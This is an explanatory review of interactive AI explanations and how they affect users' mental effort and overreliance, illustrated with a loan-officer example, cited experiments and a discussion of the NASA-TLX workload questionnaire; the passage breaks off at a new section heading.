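# Interactive AI explanations: their effects on mental effort and overreliance

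## What are interactive AI explanations, and what do users control?

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's output and helps a person understand why the system produced it. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most explanations are static, meaning the user can only read a fixed chart, table or sentence. An interactive explanation responds to what the user does, such as filtering it, changing the case being examined or asking questions. Designers hope this control helps people understand the system and judge its advice, but it might also tire them or lead them to accept advice they should have rejected.

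Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for €12,000. An AI system estimates a 38% chance that the applicant will repay. The bank wants at least 50%, so the system recommends refusal, but the officer makes the final decision.

First she sees a bar chart that she cannot alter. It starts from the average estimate for all applicants, 62%, and has a bar for each item in the application. Existing debts take off 13 points, income 9 and a short time in the current job 7, while savings add 5, which brings the estimate to 38%. This is a feature-importance explanation (a "feature" is an item of input). *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of making one. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the model's output among the features. LIME fits a simpler model around the single case. According to *The Challenge of Crafting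 Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), LIME generates many altered copies of the case, runs the AI on each, and trains the simple model on the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. With LIME, the bars come from the simple model, so they are roughly right for applicants similar to this one but may be badly wrong for others.

Next she opens a what-if tool, a control that lets her edit the application and see the new output. She raises the monthly income from €2,100 to €2,500, and the estimate rises to 46%, but the advice is still to refuse. At €2,900 the estimate reaches 54%, and the advice changes to approval. She could not have learned this from the chart, because its income bar did not show amounts in euros.

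A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the applicant had earned €2,700, the system would have advised approval. An algorithm finds this change, so the user doesn't have to search for it as she would with a what-if tool. A counterfactual can therefore be static. Participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) saw theirs as a table, with the original credit application next to the altered one and the changes highlighted. The study instructions in *iFlip* (2026) caution that the change concerns the model's prediction, not the true answer. In the loan example, the counterfactual shows that an income of €2,700 would have changed the advice, but not whether the applicant would then have repaid the loan, which is what the bank cares about.

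Finally, she turns to a conversational explanation and asks in a chat window why the system advised refusal. She gets a short reply citing the debts and the income. When she asks whether anything besides income could have changed the result, she gets a second counterfactual, this time about the debts. A recent research system, *Explanation Navigator* (2026), has much the same layout, with one pane for the applicant's details and predicted score, one for the current explanation and one for the conversation. When the chat brings up a second explanation, the first stays on the screen so that the user can see how the two relate.

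Had the bank put the chart, the counterfactual and the what-if tool behind tabs on one screen, she would have had an explanation dashboard.

### Where static ends and interactive begins

Researchers distinguish static from interactive explanations in different ways. *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz's review of 91 publications, adopts an earlier definition by Arya and colleagues, in which a static explanation "does not change in response to feedback from the consumer", while an interactive one lets people drill down or ask for another type of explanation until they are satisfied. In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) call an explanation interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation is shown, compared or tested. Switching tabs and editing the income both count under this definition.

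In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), Sokol and Flach use a stricter definition, in which a truly interactive explanation lets the user shape its content. They look at tools that let people choose among explanation techniques or manipulate a plot, and conclude that "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". The bank's dashboard would not meet their definition if its tabs only switched between ready-made displays.

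The broader definition is more useful for questions about effort and reliance, because choosing among tabs takes attention whether or not the system computes anything new. But Sokol and Flach identify a real difference in what the user controls, and much of the literature blurs it.

### Selective, mutable and dialogic techniques

The best-known classification comes from Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*. They reviewed 48 empirical studies in which people used interactive explanations, and grouped the techniques by the part each plays in the mental process of explaining. (On cognitive load and overconfidence, they report, the studies conflict.)

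Selective techniques let the user pick out part of the available information. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, built one for a model that identifies birds, with a slider that hides or restores the less important parts of the explanation. The loan officer would do the same by hiding every bar under eight points.

A mutable technique lets the user change something and see what happens. The what-if tool is one example. Another is an interface by Cheng and colleagues, described by Chromik and Butz, that let people freely adjust the details of university applicants and see how an admissions model's predictions changed. People who used this interface understood the model better but needed more time.

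Dialogic techniques work by question and answer. Sokol and Flach's Glass-Box is an early example that used loan data. People could speak or type questions about a fictional applicant's credit score. They could also correct the applicant's details in the same way, for instance by saying that the person was 27, not 45.

### Three things a user can control

The classification describes how the user and the system interact, but it doesn't cover what the user can change. A second distinction helps describe those controls.

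Sometimes the user controls only *what is shown*. For example, hiding the short bars on the loan chart or opening a different tab doesn't change the other bars. Panigrahi and colleagues' slider works this way, and so does their label that appears when the user points at part of the bird.

Sometimes the user controls *how the explanation is computed*. The loan officer knows that the applicant cannot earn more this year, so she asks for a counterfactual that leaves income alone. The explanation changes, but the application and the AI stay the same. Glass-Box accepted a small set of question forms for such requests. "Why?" returned the shortest counterfactual, "Why despite?" returned one that avoided the features the user named, and "Why given?" returned one that had to use them. Users who kept asking got further counterfactuals, each needing at least as many changes as the last, until none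 remained.

*ReasonX* (2026) goes further by letting users add and withdraw constraints and adjust the distance function, which measures how big a change is. The distance function matters because a counterfactual is supposed to be a small change, and somebody has to decide whether €600 more income is a smaller change than €5,000 less debt. In a static explanation, the developer has already made that decision, usually where users can't see it.

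Sometimes the user controls *the input being tested*, as in the what-if tool. The AI then runs on a new case, and both the output and its explanation may change.

These kinds of control don't correspond to the categories in the Bertrand classification. A user can type a request to see another chart, to leave income out of the counterfactual, or to try the application again at €2,900, and all three are dialogic. If an experiment finds that people with a chatbot accept more bad advice, the cause may be the conversation itself or something it allowed them to do.

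Panigrahi and colleagues offer some evidence that the effects of interactive explanations depend on what users control. Their 24 participants tried static explanations, the slider, the pointing labels, and a set of six two-option menus for editing the bird, which allowed 64 possible birds. Half of the participants said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. Half found the editing menus overwhelming, because several parts of the explanation could change at once and they could not tell which edit had caused the changes. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one edit and undid it before trying the next. Six people cleared up a misunderstanding of the static chart by editing the bird and watching the bars. The study was small, used mock-ups, and did not test whether anyone followed wrong advice.

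Some systems also let users change the AI itself. Sokol and Flach describe an email sorter by Kulesza and colleagues that shows which words counted towards a category and lets the user change their weights. If a loan officer adjusted an AI this way and then agreed with its advice, she would partly be agreeing with herself. Results from such systems therefore do not carry over easily to explanations of an AI that users cannot change.

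### Why researchers wanted interactivity

Much of the case for interactive explanations rests on how people explain things to each other. Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Several of his findings are relevant to interactivity.

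People ask contrastive questions. "Why did this happen?" nearly always means "Why this rather than that?", though the speaker often doesn't say what "that" is. When the loan officer asks why the system advised refusal, she may want to know why it didn't advise approval, why it didn't advise a smaller loan, or why last week's applicant was approved on the same income. Each question has a different answer, and a static chart shows only one, chosen before she asks.

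People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They are content with one or two causes, chosen to suit the listener. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who sees explanation as a conversation meant to "resolve a puzzle in the explainee's mind". It follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative talk, under which speakers should say what they believe to be true, say only as much as the listener needs, stay relevant, and be clear. A fixed chart that suits a trainee will tell a veteran several things she already knows. A large literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), found broad agreement across disciplines that explanation is a dialogue.

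Weld and Bansal argue that an exact account of a large neural network would be far too complicated to follow, and that any simplification leaves out part of the truth. To help users trust that a simple explanation leaves out nothing important, they propose letting users explore the explanation further until they are satisfied. They list follow-ups a system should support, including naming a different alternative, asking for more detail, asking which training examples mattered and altering the input.

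The argument's weak point is the word "satisfied", since people may feel satisfied and stop asking before they have understood. The analogy with human conversation is also imperfect. Sokol and Flach point out that two people talking share a lot of background knowledge, while a person and a machine usually do not. A slider gives the officer more to do, but it isn't based on what puzzles her.

Users had grown impatient with one-way explanations. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners: 14 doctors who also did research, and 12 policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. All already used explanation methods like LIME and SHAP and were glad to get some understanding of the models. But 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation, 24 disliked being unable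 to follow up, and 23 wanted to ask their own questions. When asked what else explanations should offer, 24 brought up some form of dialogue before the interviewers did.

These lopsided numbers reflect what the interviewees wanted in a tool. Nobody measured how well they made decisions with one. Chromik and Butz cite work on recommender systems by Tsai and colleagues, which suggests that the interfaces people prefer do not guarantee equally good performance. Also, 24 of the 26 interviewees disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was. More control does not fix that, because an officer can question an explanation at length and still not know whether it is accurate.

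*Mediators* (Feldhus et al., 2022) gives reducing the user's cognitive load as one reason for building conversational explainers. Another hope is that chat will make explanations accessible to people without technical training. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) notes that tools for editing inputs still require a basic understanding of machine learning. Whether chat reduces cognitive load has to be tested, and the answer depends on what "load" means.

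### Load, effort and reliance

*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task and its interface place on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. *Mental effort* is how hard the person works to meet that demand. The two can differ. For example, a dashboard with five tabs and a chat window imposes a heavy load on a loan officer who tries to use all of it, but she makes almost no effort if she just glances at the word "refuse" and clicks.

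Reliance depends on what she does with the advice and whether the advice was correct. Here, the advice is wrong if the AI recommends refusing someone who would have repaid or approving someone who would not have.

| | The AI's advice is right | The AI's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

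Appropriate reliance therefore sits on a diagonal: the user has to tell good advice from bad. An explanation that made the officer more willing to accept everything would reduce underreliance and increase overreliance at the same stroke. *Selective Explanations*, a study of explanations that draw on human input, describes the field as moving for this reason from the aim of raising trust to the aim of helping people discern correct predictions from incorrect ones. (Turning the table into a number takes some care, because a user may reach the AI's wrong answer without its help.)

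Trust is an attitude and overreliance is a behaviour, so a study that measures only trust does not measure overreliance. The officer may report on a questionnaire that she has little faith in the system and still follow every refusal, because she has forty applications to get through and checking is slow. Or she may trust it a good deal and still catch its mistakes.

Overconfidence is different because it is a belief a person holds about herself. After ten minutes with the income control, the officer may feel sure that she knows how the system treats income, and be wrong. She might then accept a bad refusal because she thinks she has checked it, or overrule a sound one because she thinks she knows better.

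## Why might more control increase effort or dependence?

There are four common reasons to expect the loan officer to do worse with a what-if tool than with a chart she cannot alter. The tool may use up attention she needs for the decision, make her feel she understands more than she does, make her more willing to follow a system she has helped shape, or help her find support for what she already thought. The tool may also make bad advice easier to catch, which is a good reason to expect her to do better. These accounts make different predictions, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

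### Operating the controls takes working memory

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, divides the load of a task into three parts. *Intrinsic load* comes from the material itself and grows with the number of things a person has to consider together. For example, it is harder to judge how debts and income combine than to judge either alone. *Extraneous load* comes from the way an interface presents the material, as when someone has to remember a number from one screen while she looks for another. *Germane load* is the work that goes into learning. (Later versions of the theory no longer count germane load as a separate source. They treat it as the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic load.)

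To use the what-if tool, the officer has to choose a value to change, remember that the original estimate was 38%, compare it with the new one, and put the old value back. None of this helps her judge whether the applicant will repay, so the effort is extraneous. But if an edit teaches her how the system combines debts and income, some of it is germane. This makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher can call the effort germane when users do well and extraneous when they do badly.

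People with more controls are predicted to report more mental load and make worse decisions, especially when they are in a hurry or new to the tool. The effect on overreliance is less clear. An officer with little working memory to spare may take the AI's advice as a shortcut, or she may ignore it and go with her first impression.

Competing demands can damage careful reasoning. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite an experiment in which people had to remember a pattern of dots while solving problems that called for analytical thinking. They answered 16% correctly under low memory load and 3% under high load. However, participants in such experiments cannot drop the memory task, whereas a loan officer can stop using a tiring tool whenever she likes.

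### Exploring can feel like understanding

Most people understand how a zipper works less well than they think, and they discover this when they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. As Gaviria and Corredor describe it, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and they had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta).

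Controls might strengthen this illusion by teaching people how to operate a system. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An officer who has found that an income of €2,900 turns a refusal into an approval knows how to get this applicant approved, but she may not know whether the same income would help someone with larger debts. Easy access to answers could have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) proposes that people may believe they "know" whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI, which would make a chat window particularly risky.

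If this account is right, people who explore an explanation will rate their understanding higher without getting much better at predicting the AI, and this overconfidence will make them worse at telling good advice from bad.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the claim about understanding. They showed people a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of its default risk. Red and blue shading showed how much each item in a request raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Users could sort the table, draw 16 new requests, or make up a request and see the AI's prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online without one.

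The online group first studied the predictions without explanations and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. Their average rating rose to 4.75 after they explored the explanations. They then wrote down how they thought the AI worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanations. The moderated group did about as well, with 2.85 right, and their average rating fell from 4.60 after exploring the explanations to 3.73 at the end.

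People overrated what they had learned from a partly interactive explanation. But nobody in the study used a static version of the table, so the results don't show that the controls caused this, and Chromik and colleagues did not measure whether anyone accepted wrong advice. In the original work, having to explain something was enough to expose the illusion. The moderated group followed this pattern, and its average rating dropped to 3.95 after participants wrote their explanations. The online group's average barely moved at that point and fell only after the test results, when someone who had just learned that they got five of eight answers wrong would have an obvious reason to lower their rating.

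The illusion might also get worse when users are overloaded, since they would have less capacity to notice gaps in what they know. Gaviria and Corredor tested this by having 255 students rate their understanding of historical events, some while holding patterns and syllables in memory under time pressure. The added load had no direct effect on the illusion. In an exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but that could reflect differences between the students.

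### People like having a say

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they had participants forecast students' test scores for money and choose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts. Participants were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and a limit of two percentile points on the adjustment attracted about as many people as a limit of ten. In a further experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more inclined to think the model better than themselves.

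People seem to have wanted some control, and a little was enough. If the same is true of explanations, a slider will make the officer more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether or not she learns anything useful from it. She will reject less good advice and accept more bad advice. This account doesn't imply any particular change in effort.

The finding by Dietvorst and his colleagues is hard to apply to explanations for two reasons. They let people change the forecast itself, whereas a what-if tool doesn't change the advice on the real application. Their participants also forecast better when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than they were. Using an algorithm more is only a problem when people use it in the cases it gets wrong.

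### Users look for what they expect

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, were told it fitted, and announced the wrong rule. The real rule allowed any three increasing numbers. They could have discovered their mistake by trying a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

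A what-if tool allows the same mistake. Suppose the officer already thinks the applicant has too much debt. She raises the debts, sees the estimate fall, and takes this as confirmation. She has learned that more debt lowers the AI's estimate, but not whether the AI gave this applicant's debt too much weight. Most of the people who edited birds in the study by Panigrahi and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which is good experimental practice, but even a careful tester may run only the tests she expects to confirm her view.

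The predicted effect of exploring an explanation depends on what the user thought first. If she and the AI make the same mistake, exploring will make her surer of it. If the AI is right and she disagrees, exploring may give her reasons to reject good advice. An experiment that only counts how often people agree with the AI could miss both effects, because the first raises that count and the second lowers it.

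### Control can make checking cheaper

The discussion so far has treated the officer's response as involuntary. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) instead assume that people choose how much to engage. For example, they note that few people would send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss without reading it. In their view, people rely on a machine when checking it isn't worth the effort.

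In the model described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a person either relies on the AI or engages with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. Each strategy has benefits, such as pay or professional pride, and drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes. The person weighs these, perhaps unconsciously, and chooses the strategy that seems best. The paper describes the model in words, but a simple version is easy to write mathematically.

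Let *B* be what a correct decision is worth to the officer, *p* the chance of a correct decision if she relies on the AI, and *q* the chance if she engages. Relying costs her no effort and engaging costs *c*. Relying is then worth *pB* to her, and engaging is worth *qB* − *c*. She engages when

*c* < (*q* − *p*)*B*.

The right-hand side is the most effort that checking is worth. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points to her, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she is right 95% of the time if she engages. Engaging is then worth up to (0.95 − 0.80) × 10 = 1.5 points of effort. If she can either work alone or check the AI's explanation, only the effort of the easier option counts.

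| Situation | Cost of working alone | Cost of checking the explanation | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple application, static chart | 1 | 0.5 | Engages, as she would have without the chart |
| Hard application, static chart | 4 | 3 | Relies on the AI |
| Hard application, what-if tool that quickly exposes errors | 4 | 1 | Checks the advice |
| Hard application, clumsy what-if tool | 4 | 5 | Relies on the AI |
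| Hard application, static chart, correct decision worth 30 points | 4 | 3 | Checks the advice, since up to 4.5 points of effort is now worthwhile |

An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it brings the cost of engaging below the threshold. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that this is why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one of them, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. (The model also gives a reading of cognitive forcing, meaning interface rules that make people think before accepting advice: they raise the cost of relying.)

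In this model, an interactive control can raise or lower the effort of checking. A control that is awkward to use raises it, as cognitive load theory would suggest, and one that answers the officer's question at once lowers it. Under the formula, checking an AI that is right 94% of the time is worth only 0.1 points of effort, so the officer may sensibly stop checking. The effort of checking is hers, but much of the harm from an error falls on an applicant whom the AI wrongly turns down.

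### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their model in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. With four exits, a person who guesses will match a wrong answer from the AI a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a yes-or-no task. The mazes were easy (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made four out of five correct, which is close to the 83.5% that people managed on their own in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, then worked without it. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

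The main explanation highlighted a path from the start to the exit the AI had chosen. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error without solving the maze.

The first study (340 people) varied the difficulty of the maze and compared showing people the AI's answer alone with showing them the answer and the highlighted path. Without the path, people overrelied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path reduced overreliance on hard mazes by 1.74 in the statistical model's units, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. Given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. The path had no clear effect on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on medium mazes, where they had expected a reduction.

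The result for hard mazes is solid, and a later study replicated it. The result for easy mazes is much less certain. Its interval runs from −1.68 to 2.17, which includes the effect found in hard mazes, and the researchers did not directly test whether the two effects differed. The study therefore doesn't establish that explanations help more as tasks get harder, though this is plausible.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which gave the same route but took more work to use. The researchers recruited 170 new people and compared them with those who had seen highlighted paths in the first study. On both medium and hard mazes, people with written directions overrelied more than people with highlighted paths. They did no better or worse than people who had seen no explanation. This counts against the idea that people trust an AI more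 simply because it offers an explanation, since written directions would then have been worse than no explanation.

In the third study, which was exploratory, the researchers made errors on hard mazes even more obvious. The path stopped at the wall for 16 people, and turned blue after crossing the wall for 15 others. Overreliance fell to zero with the blue path. This is unsurprising because the color change almost marks the answer as wrong, and 15 people are too few to draw strong conclusions about how general the result is.

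In the fourth study, 114 people each did some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and some for 50 cents. They overrelied less when the bonus was 50 cents. Of the five studies, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that overreliance is a fixed bias, because only the reward changed, not the maze or the AI.

The fifth study (76 people) measured how much participants valued explanations, using a method called cognitive effort discounting. They chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. The offer was meant to fall if a person took the explanation, and it rose if she turned it down. After five choices, the offer should settle near the amount at which she has no preference. If that amount is 60 credits, she is willing to give up 40 credits for the explanation, so its value to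 her is 40.

People valued the highlighted path 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and 19 credits more than the written directions. These are small sums, since 100 credits on a medium maze were worth 10 cents. When somebody takes the explanation at 50 credits and again at 25, the formula printed in the paper raises the offer to 37.5 instead of lowering it. It also caps the measured value of an explanation at about 67 credits. If the experiment used this formula, it understated the value for the people who liked the explanations most. The order of the explanations would probably be the same, but the amounts are unreliable.

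Together, the studies are good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and reward, but it is uncertain how far this extends beyond mazes. Before these experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because there didn't seem to be a large effect. They thought this was because people could skim five paragraphs almost as easily as one. That may be right, but the evidence for the model still comes from a task chosen after another had failed.

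More importantly, a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, and few explanations expose errors that clearly. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that SHAP and similar methods do not necessarily reveal whether a prediction is correct. The loan officer can edit an application all afternoon and still find no proof of an error. The maze explanations were also not interactive. The studies support the claim that people overrely on AI less when its answers are easy to check, but they do not show whether sliders and what-if tools make checking easy.

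### Loan decisions with different explanations

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, ran a harder test, with real explanation methods and a task where errors were less obvious. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. One group had no AI. The others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy (83%). Four of these groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar past cases, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. The counterfactuals were static, so users could not ask for different ones. To measure cognitive load, the study had people rate the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7 after making it.

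Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it did not. In analyses added after the main tests, counterfactuals were associated with lower mental load and more reliance on the AI when it was correct. This fits the cost-benefit model, in which a useful explanation should make good advice easier to recognise.

The reported effects, however, are interactions, meaning they compare the effect of counterfactuals when the AI was right with their effect when it was wrong. An interaction can appear because people accepted more good advice, less bad advice, or both. The accuracy results suggest that people mostly accepted less bad advice. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, and the interaction with correct advice was −0.84. If the 0.87 describes cases where the AI was wrong, as it would in the usual model setup, then counterfactuals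 helped people reject wrong advice and made almost no difference when the advice was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

That would be more favorable to counterfactuals than the researchers' own summary, which says that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but may confuse people when the AI is right. It also changes the meaning of the load result. The difference in load, about half a point on the seven-point scale, could have come from less work on correct advice, more work on wrong advice, or some of each. If people worked harder when something looked wrong, the extra effort is what a designer would want. But these analyses were done after the fact, and only three of the eight requests came with wrong advice, so something peculiar to those three applicants could have produced the pattern.

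The study also suggests that people don't always make better use of explanations they find easier. Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart. The similar past cases had no measurable effect, although they appeared in almost the same kind of table as the counterfactuals. An explanation seems to help when it lets someone easily test the advice, and one that is easy to read may not do that. The officer's bar chart, for example, is easy to read but doesn't help her decide whether to disagree with the advice.

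The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, participants found the decisions easier, and their odds of agreeing with the AI more than tripled. But the AI was sometimes confident and wrong, and in one such case 85% of participants agreed with it. A low load rating can therefore mean that checking took little effort or that people hardly checked.

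Under the cost-benefit model, people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, should find checking less burdensome and so check more. But Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy or load between people high and low in the trait. In the hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no sign that the trait changed how explanations affected overreliance, though an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes did find one. Perhaps the questionnaire is a poor measure of how burdensome a person finds effort in a particular task. If not, the model needs a better explanation of why some people check and others don't.

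### Which results would tell the accounts apart?

Four of the five accounts could explain why people with a what-if tool might accept more wrong advice than people with a static chart, so that result alone would not show which of the four is right. They differ on what else should happen and what should make the effect go away.

| Account | What else should happen | What should weaken the effect |
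|---|---|---|
| Controls use up working memory | Load rises and decisions get worse even when the AI is right | Practice, more time, or a display that keeps earlier results in view |
| Exploring creates an illusion of understanding | Rated understanding rises much more than the ability to predict the AI | Having to explain the AI's behaviour before deciding |
| People like having a say | Acceptance of good and bad advice rises together, even with a trivial control | Taking away control but showing the same information |
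| Users look for what they expect | The effect depends on the user's first opinion | A prompt to test the opposite view |
| Checking gets cheaper | Acceptance of wrong advice falls, and acceptance of right advice does not | Controls that cannot expose the AI's errors |

One useful experiment would pair each user of a what-if tool with someone who watches a recording of her session. Both would see the same edits and outputs, but only the user would operate the controls. If operating the controls tires people, the watcher should report less mental load and make better decisions. The watcher should also accept less advice, both good and bad, if having a say makes people easier to persuade. One weakness of this comparison is that a watcher cannot pursue her own questions and may learn less as a result. Testing afterwards how well each person predicts the AI's outputs would show whether this had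 happened.

Varying the reward for correct decisions could help separate a lack of capacity from a lack of motivation. If the officer accepts bad advice because checking isn't worth the trouble, a larger reward should make her check more, as it did in the mazes. If the controls already use all her working memory, a larger reward will do little. An experiment could give half of the participants a static chart and half a what-if tool, and offer either a small or a large bonus within each group. It would also need to record participants' opinions before they see the advice, to distinguish people misled by the AI from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

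## How is mental effort measured?

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they infer it from people's ratings of how hard they worked, the time they took, their performance when given a second task, or recordings of their pupils and brain activity. These measures often disagree, so whether a what-if tool appears to raise effort can depend on which measure a study used.

### NASA-TLX

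The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and her colleagues at NASA developed in the 1980s for aviation. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation, to find out what makes work feel demanding. The questionnaire has six scales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Five run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a low rating on that scale means the person thinks they did well.

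The person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight. Suppose the loan officer fills in the questionnaire after a session with the what-if tool:

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving did the task require? | 70 | 5 | 350 |
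| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it require? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How successful were you? | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to perform as you did? | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel? | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **260** | **15** | **810** |

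Her weighted score is 810/15 = 54. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" TLX score. For her, that is 260/6 = 43.3.

The raw score is lower because it counts physical demand, which she considered irrelevant, as much as mental demand. It is also less sensitive to changes in mental demand, which she cares about most. If a more complicated tool raised her mental demand by 12 points, the weighted score would rise by 4 and the raw score by 2.

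But the weights are somewhat arbitrary too. *Weight watchers* points out that anyone who compares the scales consistently has to give the top scale a third of the total weight and cannot make two scales equally important. The officer may think that mental demand is nearly all of her workload, but she can't express that through the comparisons. A colleague who gave the same six ratings but ranked the scales in the opposite order would score 32.7.

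Researchers disagree about whether to use the raw or the weighted score. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the two and found the raw score sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same, "so it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full procedure, which includes the weighting, because the two scores can differ greatly in specific cases. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, consider the weighting obsolete. The choice may matter little within one experiment if everyone gets the same version, but it matters more when comparing scores across studies, such as a 54 from one and a 43 from another.

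### What happens when studies change the questionnaire

Such comparisons are often impossible. Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 papers that measured workload, all from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Two reported using the weights, 14 reported using the raw score, and most were unclear about which they used. Fourteen had modified the scales, for example by using seven points. Twenty compared the scales separately without calculating an overall score, six used only some of the scales, and two used mental demand alone.

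Studies following these practices could report the officer's answers as 54, 43.3, 70 (mental demand alone), 60 (the average of mental demand, effort and frustration) or about 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Misreading a scale can also change the score. If she thought the performance scale ran from poor to good and marked 70 instead of 30, her weighted score would be 62 rather than 54.

Hart thinks looking at the scales separately helps designers find the source of a problem. A total can also mislead in research on explanations. If the what-if tool responds slowly, frustration may raise the total even though the officer is thinking no harder than before. But dropping scales creates a new questionnaire, and Hart says researchers should test its validity before they rely on it. Mental demand alone is also an imperfect measure of effort, because people rate what the task required, not how hard they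 tried.

Even a standard score is hard to interpret on its own. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another in which two groups of people who had only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. They also cite evidence that the steps on workload scales are unequal, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than a score of 60. There is also no agreed score above which workload is too high, and Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from finding one.

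Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the raw score changes with difficulty. They had 98 people type with a single key while a highlight moved across groups of letters, staying on each group for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version. People with the hard version needed about twice as many highlight steps per character (11.8 against 5.6), but they didn't report more workload. Their average score was 48, compared with 52 for the easy version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

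Babaei and colleagues conclude that NASA-TLX may not be sensitive enough for this kind of research. However, each step in the hard version took half as long, so people spent about the same time on a character in both versions (5.9 seconds in the hard one and 5.6 in the easy one). The hard version may therefore not have been much harder. Each person also tried only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. The experiment is a reason to be careful with null results, especially when each participant sees only one interface, but it doesn't show that NASA-TLX misses large differences in effort.

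### Single questions and scales for types of load

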